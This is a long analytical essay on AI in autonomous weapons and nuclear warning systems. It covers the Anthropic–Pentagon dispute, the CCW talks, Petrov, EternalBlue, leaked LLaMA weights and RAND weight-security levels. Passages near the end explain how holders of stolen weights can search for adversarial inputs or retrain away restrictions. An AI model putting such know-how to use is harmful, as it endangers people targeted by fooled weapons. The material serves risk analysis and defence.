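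Control in advance depends heavily on prediction, however, so it is vulnerable to the unexpected interactions that normal accident theory attributes to complexity. A commander who allows attacks on military vehicles in a certain valley for two hours has to foresee who will be there and what the software will classify as a military vehicle. If refugees enter the valley after 20 minutes, the limits will eventually end the attacks, but they do not distinguish refugees from troops. Limits reduce the harm from an unforeseen mistake, while a person with a working link to the weapon may be able to prevent the mistake. A careful armed force would want both, and would set tighter limits where it expected to lose the link.

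Some philosophers think that humans don't need to control a weapon at the time it acts. A 2026 article in *Ethics and Information Technology* defends weapons without this "contemporaneous" control. One argument for this position is that people already use weapons they cannot recall, such as the HARM missile, and hold the person who launched them responsible. Another is that soldiers make mistakes out of fear, anger and exhaustion. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine free of these might obey the laws of war more reliably. If a weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers would, insisting on human approval could lead to more civilian deaths.

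That is a serious argument, and automation bias strengthens it because the human check may be less effective than people assume. But it depends on knowing that the weapon makes fewer mistakes, which testers can rarely show for a learned model in a real war. Even a lower average error rate would not settle the question if the remaining mistakes came from one flaw shared by a whole fleet. The argument is most convincing for weapons with narrow tasks and short flights, where a commander can foresee at launch nearly everything that matters.

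### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026 these questions led to an open dispute between the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, Anthropic's contracts did not let the department use Claude to spy on Americans en masse or to wage "lethal autonomous warfare". In January, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept such a term within three days.

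Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons, which take people out of the loop entirely, "may prove critical for our national defense". But he objected that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for them, and that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but the department had not accepted.

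On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A month earlier, a federal judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under a different law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the September ruling. Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought it probably would.

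Both sides were worried about unpredictable behaviour. Anthropic feared that a model would attack the wrong people. The majority of the court took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. That concern is plausible, because Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had put safeguards into its models as well as its contracts. A safeguard can surprise users who don't know what triggers it. But removing it doesn't make the model reliable, and the court did not rule that Claude was fit to select and attack targets.

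Amodei's argument concerns large, general models and does not automatically apply to a small recogniser in a munition. A company's refusal also provides only limited control. It can keep one model out of a weapon, but the armed forces can turn to another supplier, and the commander who uses that supplier's model gains no time or understanding from the refusal.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

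Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its presentation.

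The 2025 drafts from the CCW Group of Governmental Experts made "context-appropriate human judgement and control" a requirement for using autonomous weapons lawfully. The phrase combines the American word "judgment" with the campaigners' "control". Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists several versions of the text and a background paper on the requirement. The drafts' measures for securing such judgement and control included limits on the types of targets and on how long, where and on what scale a weapon may operate. Under this approach, the law would not require a person to approve every attack, and a weapon with no human in the loop could be lawful if its users restricted it tightly enough.

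The draft was still in dispute in early 2026. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks, reported complaints that previously agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems as well as those that do not allow meaningful or context-appropriate control. The missing wording matters for accidents because, if people control a weapon mainly through limits they set in advance, they have to be able to predict what it will do within those limits.

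The treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Two days later, in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act at once to preserve meaningful human control. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding agreement, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

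On 21 November the conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, it asked the experts to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They can write its provisions in full, but states will not decide whether it is binding until the drafting is done. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty.

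The delay leaves time to make the wording more exact, but exact wording will be hard to enforce. The same drone may need approval for every strike or for none, depending on a software setting that a foreign inspector cannot see from the outside. A limit on the number of missiles it carries would be much easier to check than a promise that its controllers will understand each target before they approve it.

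## Artificial intelligence in nuclear warning and command

Governments that cannot agree on a treaty about autonomous weapons have found it easier to promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That promise covers only the final decision. People already held that decision during the American false alarms that Sagan studied, and the errors arose earlier, in the sensors, computers and messages used to warn leaders of an attack. Armed forces are now considering AI for those parts of the system.

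### Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet satellites

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who want a human in the loop of nuclear command are thinking of someone like Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow. It received data from Oko, a new satellite network that watched American missile fields for the heat of a launch. The computer reported one missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

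Petrov doubted the warning partly because he expected a real American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, since five would have left the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also did not fully trust the new satellites, and colleagues who looked for other signs of a launch found none. He telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. In 2013 he told the BBC that he had not been completely sure he was right until 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened.

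Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines. No part had broken. As with the F-22s at the date line, the designers had not allowed for the conditions the equipment encountered.

Petrov considered how many missiles a sensible attacker would fire, which was not in the computer's satellite data. But the incident is weak evidence that another officer would have done the same. Petrov thought that his civilian education had helped, and that colleagues with purely military training might have passed the warning on. His best argument, that a real attack would involve more missiles, could also have been wrong, since an attacker might fire a few first to destroy the Soviet command.

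Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. War was possible, but Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. His superiors would also have had to believe the warning, and Soviet leaders would have had to act before ground radars could show it was false.

Petrov doubted the warning partly because the system was new. An officer would have less reason to doubt a system that had been right for years, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that people watch a consistently reliable machine less closely.

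### The renewal of the American arsenal

The United States is replacing its nuclear weapons and modernising the network used to command them. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Pentagon's request for the 2027 financial year included $16 billion for Columbia-class submarines, $6.1 billion for the B-21 bomber and $4.6 billion for Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman missile. These figures do not show how much the Pentagon will spend on software or AI.

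Until 2019, one of the systems that carried orders to American nuclear forces still used eight-inch floppy disks. Equipment that old is hard to repair, but an enemy cannot easily reach it through a network. Modern software can detect more faults and encrypt messages better, but it also connects parts that used to be separate, so one part is more likely to affect another in ways nobody planned.

The renewal is also late. Sentinel was due to enter service in September 2030, but in 2024 the Pentagon announced a delay of at least three years. Congress then dropped a proposed deadline of September 2033 from its 2026 defence act. In *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, the Federation of American Scientists interprets this as a lack of confidence that the Air Force could meet the deadline. Because of the delay, old and new equipment will probably have to work together for longer.

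Analysts disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear warning and command. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, describes AI in nuclear operations as "an emerging reality". Both can be right, because an intelligence tool bought for conventional war may also shape what a president hears in a nuclear crisis, even if nobody has installed it in the nuclear command network.

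### From the sensor to the leader

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile launched from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15 minutes or less. The times in the table are rough estimates for the half-hour flight.

| Step | Time available | What AI does or might do | Effect on complexity and slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | About a minute | Filter out false missile tracks and spot faulty sensors | Fewer false alarms, but some errors that are harder to foresee |
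| Assessment | A few minutes | Combine satellite, radar and intelligence data | Faster analysis, but separate sources may stop checking one another |
| Options | Planners prepare most of them in advance | Help with planning and targeting | Little change in peacetime, less slack if software rewrites plans in a crisis |
| Decision | Perhaps ten minutes, possibly much less | Summarise and advise | Less slack if leaders must rely on the summary to keep up |
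| Transmission | A few minutes | Protect networks against cyberattack | Better security, but a defence that wrongly blocks a message could cut off a command post |

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning detection software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or check for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. A tool of this last type might have detected the failing chip at NORAD in 1980, but a much simpler program might have done so too.

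Assessment is harder because a real launch may not be an attack. The Air Force fired an Atlas missile from Vandenberg during the Cuban missile crisis, and a perfect detector would have reported it. Agahi points out that judging whether a launch is a threat requires political and military context that an AI system may lack.

The Pentagon nevertheless wants software that goes well beyond detection. Its Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for AI that combines video, satellite images, radar data and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats, in a solicitation titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* that closed in September 2026. New data must reach the display within five seconds, preferably two. The software is to produce images for people and send its results directly to other machines "to drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". Its alerts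 should support workflows with an analyst in the loop, a person on the loop, or full automation.

The solicitation covers missile threats in general and does not propose automatic nuclear launches. The direct link between machines matters more for accidents than the speed of the display. Saving a few seconds hardly changes a missile's half-hour flight, but if an alert automatically starts precautions such as sending up command aircraft, a false alert can produce visible military activity before anyone has questioned it. DIU also requires the software to show its reasoning, its confidence and the origin of its data, which would help an officer who has time to read them.

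AI could also be used in nuclear planning. Planners who use it months before a crisis have time to check the results. If software draws up options while missiles are in flight, the leader still chooses, but only among the options the software provides.

Machines already handle much of the last stage of nuclear command, which is sending the orders. The American system for this delivers orders automatically once a person activates it. The Soviet Perimeter system went further, though Horowitz notes that accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most accounts, Perimeter would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to attack if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond.

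Perimeter did not use AI, and it may have reduced the pressure to launch on an uncertain warning, because leaders who expect retaliation even if they are killed have less reason to do so. But Perimeter treated silence as a sign that the leaders were dead, and silence can have other causes. In 1961, one failed switch cut Strategic Air Command's lines to both Thule and NORAD.

### Whether AI would make warnings safer

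The best argument for AI in warning systems is that people are already overloaded and make mistakes. As sensors multiply, analysts may not be able to process the data in time. Software that checks within seconds whether a satellite or a faulty radar caused a warning could give officers several more minutes to consider the warnings that remain. Horowitz adds that modern armed forces rigorously test their systems.

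How much a better filter helps depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose attacks occur *a* times a year on average, the system never misses one, and it also produces *f* convincing false alarms a year. Then:

**chance that an alarm is real = *a* / (*a* + *f*)**

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack comes once in 1,000 years and a false alarm once a year. Only about one alarm in 1,000 is then real. If AI reduces false alarms to one a century, the figure rises to about 9 percent. That is a great improvement, but ten alarms out of 11 would still be false, and an officer who has never seen a false alarm in an entire career may find the next one very hard to doubt. A real attack is also more likely during a war than in a quiet year, and software that ignores politics cannot adjust for that.

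A hurried reader may mistake a high confidence score for the probability of an attack, when the score may mean only that a signal closely resembles a missile launch.

A more basic difficulty is that engineers have no recordings of a large nuclear attack. Many missile tests and space launches have provided real data for teaching software to recognise a rocket, but Horowitz expects developers to train attack-warning algorithms on simulated data. An algorithm trained this way might be most confident when its input is another simulation, like the one that appeared on NORAD's displays in November 1979.

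Combining data can also remove a check that has worked. In June 1980, duty officers recognised the false warning partly by comparing separate sets of data. If one model had merged the data first, officers at every post might have seen the same convincing mistake. Software could instead alert officers when satellite and radar data conflict. Whether AI adds or removes slack therefore depends a good deal on whether officers can still see the separate readings.

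Horowitz thinks the balance may change over time. Early on, people often expect too much of a new technology and miss its errors. Later, it may work better than they believe, and they may ignore accurate warnings. The dangerous period would then be the years just after a system enters service. This is plausible, but the later period is also dangerous, because long routine use is weak evidence of how a system would behave in a nuclear crisis.

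### How a conventional accident could become a nuclear crisis

In the spring of 2026, an AI error outside nuclear command brought two nuclear powers close to a confrontation. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes how an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme circulated through the American armed forces during the war with Iran.

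American forces prepared to intercept the ship. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that they called off the operation after officials found that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo. Keating adds that military aircraft were already in the air. One of CNN's four anonymous sources described the report as "entirely false" and thought it had "almost started a war".

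That source's judgement cannot be checked, since China might have answered a boarding with only a protest. Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias but acknowledges that no outsider knows how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials discovered the mistake. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad analysts had always existed. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment without seeing where the data came from.

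In the ship incident, people made all the decisions and had time to reverse them. An autonomous weapon could leave less time. If the drone that hunts radars without approval mistook a missile-warning radar for an air defence radar and destroyed it, its owners might see only a targeting error. The other side would have lost some of its ability to detect incoming missiles and could fear a nuclear strike, since an enemy planning one would want to disable its warning systems first. Damage to a satellite or communications line that serves both conventional and nuclear forces could cause the same fear.

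Autonomous systems could also cause alarm without attacking anything. Horowitz describes drones that follow mobile missile launchers and sensors that track submarines as they pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A state relies on such launchers and submarines to retaliate after a nuclear attack (its second-strike capability). If it believes an enemy can find them all, it has a reason to launch in a crisis, before it loses them.

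Horowitz's main conclusion is therefore that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to integrate AI into its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. If that is right, one country's success in tracking submarines could push its opponent to automate warning or to give commanders launch authority in advance. Fear of being tracked would be enough to cause this, even if the tracking worked badly. Escalation between automated conventional forces would add to the pressure by leaving leaders less time to find out whether an attack was an accident.

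### What the pledges cover and leave out

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call China's public agreement "a valuable first step". The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in a 2022 paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Horowitz cites all four states as examples of governments that have promised to keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. His examples do not include Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

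The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a leader who ordered a launch because an AI system wrongly reported an attack would still be keeping the promise. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, which Horowitz quotes, was broader. It promised to keep a person involved in every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, and "informing" could cover warning and assessment. But an officer who merely forwards the software's conclusion is also involved, so even this wording guarantees little without a rule about what the officer must be able to check.

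The US Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the validation of orders from command authorities or "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. It also supports using AI to strengthen the security of early warning networks and make planning more efficient. It does not ban particular uses.

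The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would go further. Liang reports that it would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Liang was uncertain whether the committee's text would get through Congress.

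Pledges about the launch decision also do little to govern what happens afterwards. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, which could in theory wait for years near an enemy's coast. A person might order every attack it makes, but nobody would be aboard to deal with a malfunction. By contrast, the general in charge of the US Air Force's nuclear bombers said in 2016 that he wanted a crew in the B-21, especially because of its nuclear role.

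The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The record of false alarms suggests two rules: no AI assessment should be able to raise the readiness of nuclear forces by itself, and duty officers should always have sensor readings that the model has not processed. An opponent could not easily verify compliance with either rule, but each government has its own reasons to adopt them.

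The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends that every nuclear-armed state hold independent, periodic fail-safe reviews of its nuclear forces and related systems. These would look for ways weapons might be used by accident, by miscalculation or without authorization. To deal with AI, reviewers would have to trace information from the president's briefing back to the sensors, through any intelligence software along the way, even if that software officially has no nuclear role. A government could begin such a review without a treaty and without revealing its command network to an enemy.

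## Why leaked software cannot be recovered, and what can be done instead

"Recovery" can mean returning a failing system to a safe state before it does serious harm, or getting back something that was lost. The duty officers who recognised NORAD's false warnings in June 1980 achieved the first kind, and a navy that raises a sunken torpedo achieves the second. Normal accident theory is about failing systems and barely covers lost ones, which is reasonable for reactors and chemical plants because they can't be carried away. But an enemy can capture an autonomous weapon, and a thief can copy its software without touching the weapon. Much of armed forces' long experience of searching for lost weapons doesn't apply to software.

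### Lost bombs at Palomares and Tybee Island

On 17 January 1966 an American B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft above Palomares, a village on the coast of Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off when they hit the ground and scattered radioactive material. A third landed in one piece. Invention & Technology's *The Day They Lost The H-bomb* reports that soldiers found these three within 24 hours, but WHOI's *The story of “Little Alvin” and the lost H-bomb* reports that they found them within weeks. WHOI is the oceanographic institution whose submersible helped to look for the fourth bomb.

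That bomb had fallen into the sea. A fisherman told Navy officials that he had seen an airman parachute into the water, but the searchers had already accounted for every airman, and officials eventually realised that he had seen the bomb. The crew of the submersible Alvin could seldom see more than 30 feet, but after repeated dives they found a track in the seabed and followed it to the bomb. On the first attempt to lift it, the hook bent and the bomb slid further down the slope, so they had to find it again. Brookings' *The Palomares “Broken Arrow”, January 1966* records that the Navy raised it from a depth of 2,850 feet on 7 April, 80 days after the crash. Officials had feared that a Soviet ship in the area might reach it first.

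The Air Force knew that the bomber had carried four bombs, and once it had found all four, two of them in pieces, there were none left for anyone else to find. The contamination was harder to deal with, and about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation went to the United States for disposal.

On 5 February 1958 a B-47 bomber collided with a fighter, and the bomber's crew dropped a hydrogen bomb into shallow water near Tybee Island, Georgia, so that they could land without explosives on board. Divers and disposal teams searched three square miles for more than nine weeks before the Air Force declared the bomb irretrievably lost. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Search & Recovery Assessment of the 1958 Savannah, GA B-47 Accident* (2001) concluded that the bomb was probably 5 to 15 feet under the seabed and advised leaving it there. The bomb lacked the removable capsule needed for a nuclear explosion,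 and its 400 pounds of conventional explosive were mainly a danger to anyone who tried to dig it up. When a private group reported raised radiation in 2004, investigators traced the readings to natural minerals, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force releases findings of Wassaw Sound survey*.

The Air Force could reach this judgement because even a lost bomb has a recorded history and is in only one place. Nobody knows exactly where this one lies, but a receipt from the day before the flight showed that the capsule was not on board, and maintenance records showed which version of the bomb it was.

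The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), which reprints the Pentagon's summaries, lists several other bombs that nobody recovered. One went down with an aircraft that rolled off a carrier in the Pacific. At Goldsboro, where part of a bomb sank too deep into waterlogged farmland to dig out, the Air Force bought the right to require permission for any digging there. Restricting digging is a reasonable substitute for recovery because the buried part stays where it is.

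### One surviving copy

A thief who copies a program leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A computer log may record that someone downloaded a file, but not how many copies that person made afterwards. A suspect who shows investigators an empty disk cannot prove that there is no other disk. Investigators would have to destroy every copy, because any that survives can be copied again.

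If investigators have a 99 percent chance of finding each copy, and the searches are independent, their chance of finding all *n* copies is 0.99ⁿ. For 100 copies this is about 0.37, and for 1,000 it is about 0.00004. To have a 95 percent chance of finding all 1,000, they would need to reduce their chance of missing each copy to about 1 in 20,000. Real searches would probably go worse, because the people most determined to keep a copy will also hide it best.

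The number of copies can also grow during the search. Suppose investigators destroy a share *d* of the copies in each round, and people make *g* new ones from each survivor before the next round. Each round then multiplies the total by:

**(1 − *d*)(1 + *g*)**

If investigators destroy 90 percent of the copies in each round and people then make ten new ones from each remaining copy, every remaining copy becomes 11 and the total grows by 10 percent per round (0.1 × 11 = 1.1).

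Partial success therefore helps much less than it did at Palomares, where finding three of the four bombs left only one to worry about. Destroying 999 of 1,000 copies of a program may slow its spread, but whoever has the last copy can do nearly everything the original thief could.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that other countries can fairly easily notice a government moving reactors, nuclear fuel or centrifuges across a border. An AI model is only a file, and they argue that very little can prevent its spread once its developer has released it openly.

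### The NSA's EternalBlue

The National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, lost control of a software weapon called EternalBlue, for example. The tool broke into computers running Microsoft Windows through a flaw in the way they share files over a network. The NSA kept the flaw secret from Microsoft for more than five years, because a repair would have made the tool useless. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool.

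| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | A Chinese hacking group is already using related NSA tools, which it has probably found and adapted |
| Early 2017 | The NSA learns of the theft and warns Microsoft |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft issues a repair for the versions of Windows it still supports |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue after failing to sell it |
| 12 May 2017 | Attackers release WannaCry, which uses EternalBlue to spread |
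| 27 June 2017 | Attackers release NotPetya, which also uses it |
| Late 2018 | Millions of computers still lack the repair |

WannaCry locked the files on a computer and demanded a ransom. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) into its effects on the English health service reported that it had affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. WannaCry had locked computers at only 34 of the disrupted trusts. The other 46 reported disruption without infection, in some cases because staff had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. This response was sensible but added to the disruption, as when trading firms paused their programs during the 2010 stock market crash.

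Every infected health organisation was running a version of Windows that lacked the repair or that Microsoft no longer supported. Officials had sent urgent alerts in March and April but had no formal way to check who had acted on them. The auditors also found no clear relationship between infection and how a trust's leadership was rated. High reliability theory suggests there would be one, although the ratings covered leadership in general, not computer security.

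NotPetya did more damage, destroying data and causing an estimated $10 billion in losses across hundreds of organisations in dozens of countries (Bateman, 2020). The Russian military was behind it, as Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reported. The attackers got in through a popular Ukrainian accounting program, according to Brookings' *How the NotPetya attack is reshaping cyber insurance*, but the infection soon spread beyond Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, which announced an indictment in October 2020, put the losses of three victims at nearly $1 billion. NotPetya also stole passwords and used them to reach computers that had been patched against EternalBlue, so EternalBlue was responsible for only part of the damage.

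The NSA still had EternalBlue after it was stolen, and once it was published, anyone could download it. Two separate groups of attackers used it on a large scale within 11 weeks of its publication. Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) compared the leak to the theft of some of the American military's Tomahawk missiles. That comparison is too mild, because if thieves took ten missiles, the Navy would know they were gone, and the thieves could fire each one only once.

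The most useful thing the NSA did was to warn Microsoft, which released a patch a month before the tool became public. But the patch also protected the NSA's own targets, so the agency could not make the stolen tool less effective without losing some of its own ability to use it.

Even that remedy was possible only because EternalBlue needed a particular flaw in the computers it attacked. A stolen program that recognises lorries or people exploits no such flaw, so its victims have nothing to repair. If the owner published what confuses the program, possible victims could use decoys or camouflage, but the owner's enemies would learn the same tricks.

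### Leaked weights, captured drones and imitation

AI models can leak without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered their weights to researchers who applied. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating, and within days a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop. The harm appears to have been limited, and that July Meta let the public download a successor, Llama 2.

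Meta's licence for its later models prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had nevertheless built a military tool on an earlier Llama model. Meta said this was unauthorised, but it had no way to switch the model off.

Captured aircraft raise a similar problem. In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone almost intact. President Obama asked for it back, but Iran refused, and in 2014 it displayed what it said was a working copy. Outsiders doubted how good the copy was and how much of the drone's data Iran had read. Returning the aircraft after a month would have done little to protect its software, because Iran's engineers could have kept a copy of anything they had extracted.

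Expendable weapons are even harder to keep from an enemy, since their owner launches them toward it. Suppose the enemy recovers one munition in 100 intact. After 300 launches, the chance that it has at least one is about 95 percent. An army that uses such weapons in large numbers should therefore assume that the enemy will soon have one to study.

Competitors can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, they send a model many questions and train another model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (September 2026) reported that three American agencies had accused six Chinese AI firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. The imitation may lack some of the original's abilities and flaws, but the original's owner cannot recover the imitation either. Imitation is not always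 clearly distinct from theft. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that researchers had already extracted entire chunks of one OpenAI model just by sending it queries.

### How a leak endangers the owner

An armed force with thousands of identical weapons may have more to fear from an enemy who studies its stolen targeting software than from one who uses it. With a copy, the enemy can privately test many images and learn which ones the software misreads.

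Suppose one image in a million triggers a certain mistake. If the owner ran 300,000 random trials before fielding the weapon, the chance of seeing that mistake was about 26 percent, while an enemy who runs five million has a better than 99 percent chance. Anyone with the weights can also search more efficiently than by random trials, by calculating how a small change to an image would alter the model's output and repeatedly changing the image in the direction that makes a mistake more likely.

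The enemy could then paint its vehicles in a pattern that the weapon ignores, or make the weapon mistake its owner's troops for a target. Because every weapon in the fleet runs the same software, the trick should work on most of them. Attackers can find some of these tricks without a leak, as Maas pointed out, but a copy of the software lets them work faster and unobserved.

The owner has the weights before an enemy does. If the owner's engineers search for flaws as hard as an enemy would, they may find and correct many of them before the weapon enters service. This is probably the best preparation for a leak, but it isn't complete, because the enemy needs to find only one flaw that the engineers missed, and can keep it secret until a battle.

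The NSA faced a danger of this kind with EternalBlue, because the American military also used Windows. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* repeats an unnamed former NSA employee's warning to the Washington Post that the whole Defense Department could have been at risk if an adversary had noticed the NSA using the tool and then used it on American computers.

### What a thief still needs

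Stolen software alone does not give a thief a working weapon. A target recogniser works best with images like those it learned from, so it may perform poorly with a different camera or at a different height. Flight software suits a particular airframe. The thief may also lack maps, target lists and current identification codes, and will not get the owner's later fixes.

Language models depend less on special equipment. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview about a report from the think tank RAND, explains why their weights are so attractive to thieves. One estimate put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million, whereas running a large model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (fragments of words). A thief avoids the training cost. Nevo, the report's lead author, acknowledges that the thief also needs some technical skill and perhaps details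 of the model's design, but considers these minor. The developer can no longer monitor how the stolen model is used, and the thief can retrain it to remove its built-in restrictions.

Leaked software also becomes outdated. Nevo thinks this matters if the concern is economic or strategic competition, although a theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. It matters much less if the concern is misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer releases a better one.

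How long a stolen weapon program stays useful depends largely on how quickly its targets change. The flaw behind EternalBlue was more than five years old when the tool leaked, but the tool still worked because so many computers had not been patched. A program that recognises one type of radar loses its value when the enemy replaces that radar, while one that recognises people could stay useful for decades.

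These limits make it hard for a small armed group to copy a sophisticated drone. They protect much less against a state with its own drones and engineers, and such a state is also the most likely to steal the software successfully.

### Keeping the software from leaking

Since nobody can reliably undo a leak, preventing one is worth a good deal of money and inconvenience. Danzig expects new technologies to spread soon after their invention. In the report for CNAS, he argued that countering a loss of control is extremely costly, and perhaps impossible, once a country depends on a technology. Designers should deal with the risk of losing control before that dependence develops.

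The 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues proposed five security levels for the weights of advanced AI models. Level 1 should stop amateurs and more capable attackers who try many targets at random. Level 5 should withstand the world's best espionage organisations, which may have more than 1,000 people and can run operations for years. According to AI Frontiers, these organisations could recruit insiders, tamper with hardware before delivery, or learn about a model from a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions.

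Protection at that level would probably require isolated computers in guarded buildings and constant checks on staff. After Edward Snowden leaked its secrets in 2013, the NSA began to require two authorised people to approve sensitive actions. AI researchers might refuse to work under such rules, but Nevo says only the small groups who work directly with the most advanced models would have to follow them.

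A simpler precaution is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that store the model's weights. The weights of a large model can take up terabytes. A thief could copy two terabytes in less than half an hour over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. If the company limits all outgoing traffic from those computers to one megabyte a second, the same theft takes about 23 days, which gives somebody a chance to notice it. The limit does little to stop an insider who can carry the weights out on a disk.

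The companies' progress is hard to judge from outside. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tightened security to guard against criminals and most other non-state attackers. Its policy did not promise protection against the most capable states, so the standard is nearer the middle of RAND's scale than the top. Nevo said that the software used to train AI models was less secure than most other software because the industry was in such a hurry. Nevo also told AI Frontiers in the spring of 2025 that there was still no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights.

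A munition need not be connected to the internet, but its software can still be stolen. Its image recogniser may take up only 50 megabytes, which a thief could copy in under a minute even at the restricted speed, and every munition carries a copy to the battlefield. The methods that protect a huge model in one data centre therefore do little for the small models most likely to be inside weapons.

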